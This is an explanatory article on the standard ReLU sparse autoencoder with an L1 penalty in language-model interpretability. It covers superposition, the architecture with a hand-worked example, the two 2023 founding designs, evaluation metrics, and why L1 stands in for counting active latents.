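# The standard ReLU sparse autoencoder with an L1 sparsity penalty

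## What is the standard sparse autoencoder, and what problem was it built to solve?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network to split that activity into parts a person can examine one at a time. It takes the list of numbers that the larger network computes at some layer and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The tool belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network computes its answers.

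The version that later papers treat as the baseline dates from 2023, when two groups applied it to language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues worked on small open models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues worked on a one-layer model they had trained at the AI company Anthropic. Both designs have a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the input, followed by a linear decoder. The hidden units use the ReLU function, which outputs zero when its input is negative. In both, the training loss is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the hidden units' outputs multiplied by a coefficient.

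### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. The list for one token at one layer is called the activation vector, written x, and has length n. Researchers mostly take x from one of two places in a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The first is the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. The second is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which contains ordinary artificial neurons, so each number in its activation vector is the output of one neuron. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied had a residual stream of 128 numbers and an MLP layer of 512 neurons.

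Single neurons would be convenient to interpret, but only some track one recognisable property. Many respond to several unrelated ones, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and they found one in their own model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When they searched for a neuron that tracks Arabic script, the only candidate had a single Arabic passage among its twenty strongest examples. There is even less reason to look at individual coordinates in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole vector, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a model with identical behaviour and entirely different coordinates.

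To explain the mixed-up neurons, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a network represents each feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of all features present, each weighted by its strength. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. The features would interfere somewhat, since one active feature would look like a faint trace of several others. This does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

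To demonstrate superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny ReLU network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in training, but the group said it was very unclear what should generalise to real networks.

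If superposition is the problem, one remedy is to train language models without it. Bricken and colleagues tried this first but gave up, because neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. They illustrate this with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each determine the next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss. The models the group trained with only one neuron active at a time did turn out polysemantic. The remaining option was to recover the directions from a model that had already been trained.

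### The decomposition and its equations

The aim is to write every activation vector in the form

```
x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m
```

where b is a fixed offset, each d_i is a direction of length one, and each f_i is a non-negative number saying how strongly direction i is present. The set of directions is the dictionary, and it stays the same for all inputs; only the f_i change. For any one input nearly all of them should be zero. Finding such a dictionary from data alone is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning.

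Bricken and colleagues set three criteria for a good decomposition: a person should be able to describe when each f_i is large, the effect of changing f_i on later layers should fit that description, and the directions together should account for a good part of what the layer does. Training does not directly enforce any of these. The autoencoder is trained only on activation vectors, without the text that produced them or the model's predictions, so its effects on those predictions can later serve as an independent check.

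In the notation of Bricken and colleagues the autoencoder works in four steps:

```
x̄ = x − b_d                      subtract the decoder bias
f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e)            encode
x̂ = W_d f + b_d                  decode and add the bias back
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + … + f_m)  loss, averaged over the data
```

The hidden units are the latents, m in number. (Many papers call them features too. Keeping the words apart matters, since whether a latent matches a property that the network really represents is an empirical question.) Four sets of parameters define the machine:

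- The encoder matrix W_e has m rows of n numbers. Each row is a detector, and its product with x̄ measures how far the input matches the pattern of one latent.
- The encoder bias b_e holds one number per latent. A negative value acts as a threshold below which the ReLU returns zero, so that weak matches caused by interference do not count.
- The decoder matrix W_d has m columns of n numbers. The columns are the dictionary, and training holds each at length one, without which the penalty would be trivial to evade.
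- The decoder bias b_d is the offset b. It appears twice, subtracted at the input and added at the output, so that the latents only have to describe departures from a typical activation vector. Bricken and colleagues started it at the geometric median of the data.

With n = 512 and m = 4,096, the sizes in their most closely studied run, the autoencoder has about 4.2 million parameters, almost all of them in the two matrices.

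In the loss, the squared error pushes the output towards the input, and the penalty pushes the activations towards zero. The L1 coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Values of λ from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some papers sum the squared errors over the n coordinates and others average them. The formula as printed sums them, as do Cunningham and colleagues, but Bricken and colleagues note in their appendix that they average them while still summing the penalty. With n = 512, a λ of 0.004 under the averaged convention is equivalent to about 2 under the summed one.

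The most unusual part of the design is that m exceeds n, whereas an ordinary autoencoder has a narrow hidden layer and learns to compress. The intuition behind a wide layer, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while any single sentence or image contains very few. Superposition leads to the same requirement, because a layer that stores more features than it has dimensions needs an overcomplete dictionary, meaning one with more directions than dimensions. But a wide hidden layer can build the same x in infinitely many ways, and with no further constraint it could just copy its input. The design therefore also requires sparsity, which singles out one of the possible answers.

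### A forward pass by hand

A small example with n = 2 and m = 3 shows each step. The dictionary directions are the unit vectors d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder rows are the same three vectors, every encoder bias is −0.2, b_d = (1, 2) and λ = 0.1. The input is x = (−0.2, 0.4).

Subtracting b_d gives x̄ = (−1.2, −1.6), which is twice d_3. Multiplying x̄ by the three encoder rows gives −1.2, −1.6 and 2.0. Adding the biases changes these to −1.4, −1.8 and 1.8, and the ReLU turns them into f = (0, 0, 1.8), so only the third latent is active. The decoder multiplies d_3 by 1.8 to get (−1.08, −1.44) and adds b_d back, so x̂ = (−0.08, 0.56). The reconstruction is off by 0.12 in the first coordinate and 0.16 in the second. The squared error is 0.0144 + 0.0256 = 0.04, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, and the loss is 0.22.

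Other activations would have reproduced x perfectly. The code (0, 0, 2) does, and so does (0.6, 0.8, 3), because its extra amounts of d_1 and d_2 cancel its extra amount of d_3. With three unknowns and two equations, there is a line of such solutions, all with zero squared error. They differ in their penalty, which is 0.20 for (0, 0, 2) and 0.44 for (0.6, 0.8, 3).

Suppose two features, d_1 and d_3, are present at once, each with strength 2. The centred input is (2, 0) + (−1.2, −1.6) = (0.8, −1.6). The encoder returns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for latent 1, zero for latent 2, and 0.6 for latent 3. The right latents are active, but their strengths are far too low because d_1 and d_3 point in partly opposite directions and so partly cancel in the input. The reconstruction error rises to 1.57, although the code (2, 0, 2) would have given no error.

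Changing the encoder row for latent 1 from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75) makes it return the correct 2, before the bias, when features 1 and 3 occur together. But the new row returns only 0.5 when features 1 and 2 occur together, which the old row got exactly right. A single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU cannot first detect which features are present and then adjust its output.

### The two founding recipes

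The two groups published within weeks of each other and used the same core method, but nearly everything else about their set-ups differed.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A one-layer transformer trained on 100 billion tokens |
| Activation vectors | Mainly the residual stream, n = 512 or 1,024 | The MLP layer, n = 512 |
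| Encoder and decoder | Tied: one matrix, transposed for decoding | Untied: two separate matrices |
| Biases | Encoder bias only | Encoder bias, plus one bias shared by input and output |
| Number of latents | A multiple of n, with ratios from 0.5 to 8 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Training data | 5 to 50 million vectors, 1 to 3 passes | About 8 billion vectors, no repeats |

Both groups drew their text from the Pile, a large public corpus, and trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The most obvious difference was scale. A run by Cunningham and colleagues took less than an hour on one graphics card. Bricken and colleagues collected activation vectors for 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, shuffled them, and trained for a million steps on batches of 8,192. They thought more data made the latents "sharper" and easier to interpret, though they called this impression subjective.

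They also had to intervene during training because some latents stopped firing altogether. At four points in the first 100,000 steps, they identified every latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They gave each one a new decoder direction, copied from an input the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, and a small-magnitude encoder row pointing the same way. This produced more usable latents than leaving the inactive ones alone, but caused sudden jumps in the loss.

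The ingredients of the sparse autoencoder are much older than its use on superposition. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, modelled the visual cortex with a code that has more elements than its input has dimensions. Their basis functions overlap, and making the code sparse means that each image uses only the ones it needs. That line of work finds the sparse code for each image by optimisation. Ng's 2011 lecture notes, *Sparse autoencoder*, taught the version in which a trained encoder produces the code in one step, and pointed out that the hidden layer may be wider than the input so long as its units stay inactive most of the time. His units were sigmoids, with outputs between 0 and 1, and "inactive" meant close to 0. The sparsity penalty in that tradition was often not L1. A common form, shown in lecture slides by Bunescu, compares each unit's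 *average* activation over the data with a target such as 0.05 and penalises the difference. The L1 version instead adds up the activations on each input. Peng and colleagues trace it to work by Coates and Ng, also from 2011. An interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge then applied the L1 autoencoder to superposition. Cunningham and colleagues built on that report, and Bricken and colleagues describe their own approach as similar to it.

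### How researchers score an autoencoder

Four measures recur throughout the literature. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues formally define two of them, L0 and loss recovered, in the 2024 Google DeepMind paper *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

**L0** is the number of latents active on an input, averaged over many inputs. In the worked example, the number was 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. L0 doesn't depend on how large the activations are, so a latent with an activation of 0.001 counts as much as one with an activation of 10.

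**Mean squared error** is the average squared difference between x and x̂. It weights errors in all directions of activation space equally, whether or not the model uses those directions.

**Loss recovered** addresses that weakness by testing the reconstruction inside the model. One runs the language model on ordinary text three times and records how well it predicts the next token: once untouched, once with the activation vectors at the chosen layer replaced by their reconstructions, and once with those vectors replaced by zeros. Writing CE for the prediction loss (cross-entropy) in each case,

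```
loss recovered = 1 − (CE_reconstructed − CE_original) / (CE_zeroed − CE_original)
```

A perfect autoencoder scores 100%, and one that always outputs zero scores 0%. The main run of Bricken and colleagues scored 79%.

The percentage makes reconstructions look better than they are, because it compares them with deleting a layer's output entirely, which is a crude baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that replacing the vectors with their average would be fairer. Results from different places in a model are also hard to compare, because deletion raises the prediction loss by different amounts. Zeroing the output of the MLP at layer 6 of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, only raises the loss from 2.54 to 2.78, so a 90% score there corresponds to an increase of about 0.023. Deleting the residual stream raises the loss far more, so the same score would correspond to a much larger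 increase. Bricken and colleagues add that, in informal tests, they could reach similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP. Reporting the increase in prediction loss directly avoids some of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues reported a closely related measure, perplexity, which is the exponential of the prediction loss. Substituting their reconstructions at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised perplexity from 25 to 40, which is an increase of 0.47 in the loss.

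**Dead latents** are latents that never activate over a large sample. They use memory and computation but represent nothing. The count depends on the sample size, because a latent for a very rare property can look dead in a small sample. In their main run, Bricken and colleagues found 168 dead latents out of 4,096 after 100 million examples. Another 292 activated on fewer than one example in a million and behaved oddly in other ways, and they set those aside too.

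Lowering λ improves reconstruction but raises L0, so an autoencoder can score well on either measure alone while doing badly on the other. Researchers therefore train several autoencoders with different values of λ and plot the best reconstruction reached at each L0. This curve is called the sparsity–reconstruction frontier.

None of these numbers measures whether a person can make sense of the latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric that would. They first tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them. They instead combined reading examples, checking how often latents fire, and testing on toy data with known answers. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) still complained that most earlier work had judged progress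 by proxies of unclear practical relevance.

### Why choose a weak method?

Bricken and colleagues describe the sparse autoencoder as a "weak dictionary learning algorithm", and they chose it knowing that stronger ones existed. The hard part of dictionary learning is finding the sparsest activations that reproduce a given input with a given dictionary. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Classical algorithms approximate the solution. Some solve an easier problem instead, and others search greedily by picking the direction that best matches the input, subtracting its contribution, and repeating on what remains. On the two-feature input above, a greedy search limited to positive weights selects d_1 and d_3. Refitting the two weights together then gives exactly 2 and 2, whereas the encoder returned 0.6 and 0.6.

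The autoencoder learns one fixed rule for encoding and applies it to every input, instead of searching for a solution each time. Statisticians call this amortised inference. Bricken and colleagues had tried several classical methods and run into overfitting. They gave two reasons for choosing the autoencoder, even though it is a weaker method.

One reason was scale. A fixed rule takes two matrix multiplications per activation vector and suits the hardware and software already used to train neural networks. The group believed that cataloguing the features of a model trained on a large and varied corpus requires a very large sample, and used 8 billion vectors. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also states that classical methods such as K-SVD do not scale to large language models. K-SVD alternates between finding sparse codes for a batch of data and updating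 the dictionary elements one by one.

That claim is now somewhat weaker. *DB-KSVD* (2025) describes a version of K-SVD that ran on 2.6 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, each 2,304 numbers long, and learned dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 elements on a single cloud machine with 128 parallel workers. These dictionary sizes overlap with those in the founding papers. The sample is about half the size of Cunningham and colleagues' smallest, and some three thousand times smaller than Bricken and colleagues'. So a classical algorithm can now learn a mid-sized dictionary from a real language model's activations, and the computational case for the autoencoder is strongest for datasets of billions of vectors.

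The other reason was a worry that iterative methods might be "too strong". They might recover features from x that the language model itself cannot access, so the dictionary would describe the vector correctly but misrepresent the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues argue that the model is certainly not solving an NP-hard problem at each layer. An MLP layer applies a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, almost exactly as the encoder does, so the encoder should find roughly the features that the next stage of the model can extract.

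This argument rests on resemblance, and it faces two difficulties. The first is that the encoder may be too weak. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) contains a theorem that an autoencoder with this kind of encoder cannot reach the best sparse code, even where compressed sensing theory guarantees that the true code is recoverable. The two-feature example shows this happening because an encoder row that suits one combination of features works badly for another. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) includes this shortfall, called the amortisation gap, in its definition of a sparse autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed it in practice. They kept the dictionaries of trained autoencoders, discarded the encoders, and computed the activations with a greedy algorithm. For standard L1 autoencoders, this gave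 clearly better reconstructions at the same L0, and correcting the overall scale of the encoder's outputs did not fully account for the difference.

A gap in reconstruction does not refute the argument, however, because the extra accuracy may come entirely from information that the model cannot use. The argument's weak point is its comparison to a single MLP layer. A language model usually has many layers, and it could use several of them to resolve what one linear map and one ReLU leave ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues grant that networks can retrieve information from non-linear representations in this way, though they expect it to be inefficient and therefore rare. Reconstruction scores cannot settle the question because they do not show which directions later layers respond to. Rajamanoharan and colleagues restate the argument of Bricken and colleagues but decline to endorse it, and they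 list whether it is true among the important questions for future work.

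## Why penalise the sum of activations instead of counting the active ones?

Researchers want to minimise L0, the number of active latents, but the standard autoencoder's loss penalises the sum of the activations instead. The penalty on a latent therefore grows with its activation, whereas L0 counts each active latent once, however large its activation. This substitution is much older than sparse autoencoders, and mathematicians know a good deal about when it gives the right answer.

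### The objective one would like to minimise

Hold the dictionary fixed and take a single centred input x̄. The most direct statement of the goal is to find the fewest active latents that keep the error within some tolerance ε:

```
minimise L0(f)   subject to   ‖x̄ − (f_1 d_1 + … + f_m d_m)‖ ≤ ε
```

One can also fix the number of active latents (L0) and minimise the error, or minimise the squared error plus λ times L0. The last form is closest to the autoencoder's loss.

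Gradient descent cannot use the count, L0. It updates each weight according to how a slight change in that weight would affect the loss, and a slight change almost never affects L0. Lowering an activation from 1.8 to 1.7 leaves the count unchanged, and so does lowering it from 0.002 to 0.001. The count drops only when the activation reaches zero, where it jumps and has no derivative. Everywhere else its slope is zero, so a λL0 term would add nothing to the weight updates.

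Without gradients, one could try every possible set of latents and fit each set's activations by least squares. With 4,096 latents, there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ sets of ten. Stanford University's lecture slides *ℓ1-Norm Methods for Convex-Cardinality Problems* put the practical limit for trying every pattern of zeros at about 15 variables.

*Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (Natarajan, 1995) gave the standard proof that this problem is NP-hard, by turning a known hard puzzle into a sparse coding problem. The puzzle gives a set of items and a list of triples of those items, and asks whether some of the triples cover every item exactly once. In the sparse coding version, the input is a vector of ones with one coordinate per item, and each triple becomes a direction with ones at its three items. (Rescaling the directions to length one only rescales the activations.) With six items,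 any code that reproduces the input needs at least two directions, because each direction is nonzero at only three coordinates. A code with exactly two exists only if two of the triples cover each item exactly once. A fast method that always found the sparsest code would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Restricting activations to non-negative values, as ReLU does, does not make the search easier. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues point out in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* that the codes in this argument contain only zeros and ones, so the argument still holds when negative values are forbidden. They also adapt the proof to the penalised form, for λ between 0 and 3.

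However, NP-hardness only describes the worst case. The sparsest code may still be easy to find when it is sparse enough and the dictionary meets certain conditions.

### Why L1 is the usual substitute

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Its best-known use in statistics is the lasso, which *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced for linear regression. The lasso minimises the squared error while keeping the sum of the absolute coefficients below a limit. This makes some coefficients exactly zero, so the fitted model uses only some of the predictors and is easier to interpret.

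With the dictionary held fixed, minimising the autoencoder's loss on a single input is a lasso problem. The dictionary directions are the predictors, the activation vector is the response, and the latent activations are the coefficients. Tibshirani put a limit on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, whereas the autoencoder penalises that sum, a variant that the signal-processing literature calls basis pursuit denoising. The ReLU also makes the coefficients non-negative, so the sum of their absolute values is the plain sum in the autoencoder's loss.

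The main theoretical argument for L1 is that it is the closest convex function to the count. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Convex functions are much easier to minimise because every local minimum is also a global one. The count is not convex, but it has a convex envelope, which is the largest convex function that never exceeds it.

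For a single entry f between −1 and 1, the convex envelope of the count is |f|. The count is 0 at f = 0 and 1 everywhere else, so a convex function that stays below it can be at most 0 at f = 0 and at most 1 at f = ±1. Because the function is convex, it must also lie on or below the straight lines joining those three points. Those lines are the graph of |f|, which is itself convex. In *Convex envelopes of complexity controlling penalties*, Jojic, Saria and Koller derive the envelope for a whole vector, which is the L1 norm provided that every entry lies between −1 and 1.

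The restriction matters because ReLU activations have no fixed upper limit. If the entries can reach R, the envelope is the L1 norm divided by R. It flattens as R grows, and with no limit the best convex underestimate of the count is zero everywhere. In practice λ absorbs the factor 1/R. The slides from Stanford University also give a version for entries with different ranges, which divides each entry by its own maximum. That version would penalise a latent whose activations reach 10 at a tenth of the rate of one whose activations reach 1. The standard autoencoder applies the same λ to both, so its penalty approximates the count less well when latents differ widely in scale.

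Jojic and colleagues show that, even within the box, adding the error to the best convex approximation of the count can give a looser approximation than finding the best convex approximation of the whole objective. But for squared error plus a count, computing the tighter approximation is as hard as solving the original problem. They also show that if the entries must be non-negative and sum to one, their L1 norm is always 1, so penalising it cannot favour a sparse solution.

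*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009), a review of the mathematics of sparse codes, places L1 in a family of penalties that sum |f_i|^p. Only p = 1 makes the problem convex and still produces exact zeros. As p approaches 0, the sum approaches the number of nonzero activations, but every p below 1 makes the problem non-convex. With p above 1, the problem is convex, but the penalty is flat at zero and no longer produces exact zeros.

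### The solution for one latent

The importance of the slope at zero is easiest to see with a dictionary of one direction d. Let a be the dot product of d and x̄, which measures how well the input matches the direction. Because d has length one, the squared error ‖x̄ − f d‖² equals (f − a)² plus a constant that does not depend on f. The best activation therefore minimises

```
(f − a)² + λf   over f ≥ 0
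```

The derivative is 2(f − a) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If that value is negative, the expression rises throughout the allowed range and the minimum is at f = 0. Together,

```
f = max(0, a − λ/2)
```

This operation is known as soft thresholding. Every match below λ/2 gives an activation of exactly zero, because near zero the penalty still has slope λ while the error falls by at most 2a for each unit of activation. A squared penalty λf² has slope 2λf, which fades as f shrinks. Its solution is a/(1 + λ), which is smaller than a but never zero unless a is. Penalising the count itself would keep a unchanged when a² exceeds λ and return zero otherwise. For λ = 0.4 the three rules give:

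| Match a | L1 penalty | Squared penalty | Count penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.43 | 2 |

The L1 rule removes the weakest match, as the count would, but it also subtracts 0.2 from the strongest one. This loss in strong activations, called shrinkage, is the drawback of a penalty whose slope is the same for activations of every size.

The formula is also a ReLU with a negative bias, which an encoder row equal to d and a bias of −λ/2 compute exactly. This makes the ReLU encoder a good match for the L1 penalty. The hand-worked forward pass above used encoder rows equal to the dictionary directions and biases of −0.2, which is the right bias for λ = 0.4. But its loss used λ = 0.1, for which the best bias is −0.05. With that bias, the third latent would have been 1.95 instead of 1.8, and the loss on the first input would have been 0.1975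 instead of 0.22.

If all the dictionary directions are perpendicular, the problem splits into a separate problem of this kind for each latent. Bruckstein and colleagues note that soft thresholding then solves it in one step. (Their objective halves the squared error, so their threshold is λ rather than λ/2.) The directions in an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be perpendicular, so different latents can reconstruct the same part of the input.

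### How the penalty chooses between codes

Changing the third direction of the earlier example to d_3 = (0.6, 0.8), with d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0, 1) as before, produces such a competition. The input x̄ = (1.2, 1.6) is twice d_3. For any c between 0 and 2, the code

```
f = (1.2 − 0.6c, 1.6 − 0.8c, c)
```

reproduces it perfectly. The sum of its entries is 2.8 − 0.4c, which is smallest at c = 2, where the code is (0, 0, 2) with one active latent. The sum of its squares is (2 − c)² + c², which is smallest at c = 1. That code is (0.6, 0.8, 1), with all three latents active.

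Codes with the same L1 norm form a diamond, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with corners on the axes. At a corner only one entry is non-zero, and along an edge only two are. If we enlarge the diamond until it first touches the set of codes that reproduce the input, they tend to meet at a corner or an edge. Codes with the same sum of squares form a sphere, which has no corners, so the point of contact usually has no zero entries. An L1 penalty therefore concentrates the reconstruction in fewer latents than a squared penalty does.

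The penalty has a probabilistic interpretation too. Park and Casella describe how the lasso solution can be read as the most probable set of coefficients when each has a Laplace prior, meaning a prior probability that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. For non-negative activations, the corresponding prior is the exponential distribution, with density κ exp(−κf). Suppose that the input is a weighted sum of dictionary directions plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. The negative logarithm of a code's probability is then, up to a constant,

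```
‖x̄ − (f_1 d_1 + … + f_m d_m)‖² / (2σ²) + κ(f_1 + … + f_m)
```

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the autoencoder's loss with λ = 2σ²κ. More noise, or smaller expected activations, calls for a larger λ.

This prior describes features poorly. A draw from an exponential distribution is positive with probability one, and half of all draws exceed 0.69 times the mean, so a code drawn from the prior would have every latent active. Zeros appear only because the most probable code tends to lie at the edge of the allowed range. Bruckstein and colleagues point to the same mismatch in image processing, where methods derived from such priors work best on images that the priors demonstrably describe badly. They attribute this success to the sparsity of the images rather than the accuracy of the prior. The probabilistic interpretation is therefore a convenient way to derive the loss, but it gives little independent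 reason to think the loss is the right one.

### When does the smallest sum give the smallest count?

Minimising the L1 norm can give a solution with many more non-zero values than necessary. In one example from Stanford University, the task is to satisfy 100 linear inequalities in 50 unknowns with as few non-zero values as possible. Minimising the L1 norm leaves 44 non-zero values, while an exhaustive method finds a solution with 32.

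For exact reconstructions there is a simple condition under which L1 cannot fail. It depends on the mutual coherence of the dictionary, written μ, which is the largest absolute dot product between any two of its unit-length directions. The theorem, as Bruckstein and colleagues state it, is that if some code reproduces the input exactly and

```
L0(f) < (1 + 1/μ) / 2
```

then that code is the sparsest one, no other code is as sparse, and it is also the only code with the smallest L1 norm. If its entries are non-negative, restricting the search to non-negative codes does not affect the result.

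The proof rests on how two codes for the same input can differ. Let f and g both reproduce the input, and let e = g − f. The directions weighted by e must then sum to zero. Taking the dot product of that sum with d_i shows that e_i has to be cancelled by the other entries, each multiplied by an overlap of at most μ. It follows that

```
|e_i| ≤ μ/(1 + μ) × (|e_1| + … + |e_m|)
```

so no single entry can hold more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the total change. For g to have an L1 norm no larger than that of f, at least half of the total change must fall on the k active entries of f, since any change elsewhere only adds to the norm. That requires kμ/(1 + μ) to be at least ½, or k to be at least (1 + 1/μ)/2. When f has fewer active entries than that, every alternative has a larger L1 norm.

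How much the theorem allows depends on how small μ can be. With more directions than dimensions some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives the minimum:

```
μ ≥ √( (m − n) / (n(m − 1)) )
```

For the sizes in the main run of Bricken and colleagues, n = 512 and m = 4,096, the Welch bound is √(3,584 / (512 × 4,095)) ≈ 0.0413. The limit on L0 is then (1 + 24.2)/2 ≈ 12.6, so the theorem covers at most 12 active latents. Only special, evenly spread dictionaries reach the Welch bound. Because μ depends only on the worst pair of decoder columns, one pair with a dot product of 0.5 lowers the limit to 1.5, or one active latent, even if the other 4,094 columns are well separated.

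Autoencoders also never reconstruct their inputs exactly. A version of the theorem for noisy data halves the limit to (1 + 1/μ)/4, which allows at most 6 active latents here. It bounds the distance between the L1 solution and the sparse code but no longer guarantees that the same latents are active. If the sparse code has 6 active latents and reproduces the input to within an error δ, the L1 solution can lie up to about 9δ away from it.

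Current autoencoders operate well outside these limits. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) compares several newer designs at an L0 of 64, on activation vectors of length 2,048 with up to 32,768 latents. Even an ideal dictionary of that size would have a worst-case limit of 23 active latents for exact reconstructions.

L1 minimisation typically does much better than its worst-case guarantee. Bruckstein and colleagues generated a random dictionary of 200 directions in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the theorem guarantees recovery only for codes with a single non-zero entry. They built inputs from random sparse codes and tried to recover the codes, with 100 trials at each level of sparsity. L1 minimisation succeeded with up to 26 non-zero entries. With noise added, it stayed close to the true code for up to about 15.

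For large random dictionaries, theory predicts a sharp transition from almost certain success to almost certain failure as the number of active entries grows. When m is much larger than n, the transition occurs at about n / (2 ln(m/n)) active entries. With n = 512 and m = 4,096, the formula gives 123, ten times the worst-case figure. This is a rough guide, because the formula is accurate only when m/n is very large. In the experiment just described, where m/n was 2, the formula gives 72, but perfect recovery ended at 26.

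These average-case results assume that the directions are random and that any combination of them is equally likely to be active. Neither assumption fits a language model well, because related features may have similar directions and often occur together. The restricted isometry property, which requires every small group of columns to be nearly perpendicular, gives guarantees without assuming randomness. Checking whether a dictionary has this property is NP-hard in general, whereas computing μ only requires comparing every pair of columns.

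### Why the guarantees do not carry over to the autoencoder

All of these results assume a fixed dictionary. The autoencoder has to learn its dictionary and codes together, which makes the problem non-convex even with an L1 penalty. Swapping two latents in a trained autoencoder, by exchanging their encoder rows, biases and decoder columns, gives another autoencoder with the same loss. If the loss were convex, averaging the weights of these two autoencoders would give a third with a loss at least as low. But the two swapped latents would be identical in the third autoencoder, so it would have one fewer direction and would usually reconstruct worse.

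Training can therefore end at different solutions depending on where it starts. Wieciech and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights can learn substantially different sets of features. The coherence theorem does not help choose between these sets, because it guarantees the sparsest code for a given dictionary, and that code can be unique even if the dictionary is wrong.

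The original case for L1 is weaker for autoencoders, because its main advantage over penalties that follow the count more closely was convexity, and training an autoencoder is non-convex whichever penalty it uses. L1's constant slope still helps by giving gradient descent a usable signal at every activation above zero. Some non-convex penalties also give it one, and researchers have tried several.

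The autoencoder also departs from the theory in how it finds its codes. The guarantees apply to the exact minimum of the L1 problem, which normally takes an iterative solver to reach. One family of solvers, called iterated shrinkage, starts from a code of all zeros and updates it in cycles. Each cycle computes the part of the input that the current code doesn't explain, takes its dot product with every dictionary direction, adds the results to the code, and applies soft thresholding. The first cycle is the same computation as a ReLU encoder whose rows are the dictionary directions, and the autoencoder stops after that cycle.

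The earlier input, which combined d_1 = (1, 0) and d_3 = (−0.6, −0.8), each with strength 2, shows what the remaining cycles contribute. For λ = 0.1, the first cycle gives 0.75 for both the first and third latents. The next three cycles give 1.20, 1.47 and 1.63, and the values converge to 1.875, the exact solution of the L1 problem. The second latent stays at zero throughout. Of the 1.25 shortfall after the first cycle, the penalty accounts for only 0.125, and stopping early accounts for the other 1.125. Adjusting the encoder rows can narrow this gap for some combinations of features but, as the earlier example showed, can make others worse.

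Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse what a single-layer encoder can recover when the dictionary is also learned. Their simplified autoencoder has tied encoder and decoder weights, no biases and no L1 penalty. For certain regular arrangements of features, they find a solution that has the lowest possible reconstruction loss but generally returns the wrong activations. In one example, three features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

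An exact solver would not recover the true strengths either. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the input unchanged, and the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) reproduces it exactly with one fewer latent. With a very small λ, an L1 solver would return almost exactly that code. The second feature is missed because of the encoder, but any method that chooses the sparsest code would miss the third, because three features active at once in two dimensions are not sparse.

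In the same simplified setting, Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact as features become so rare that an input almost never contains more than one. This requirement is much stricter than the coherence theorem's limit of 12 active latents for an exact solver with an ideal dictionary. The result does not directly describe the standard L1 autoencoder, because its biases can filter out weak interference and, in the version of Bricken and colleagues, its encoder need not match its decoder.

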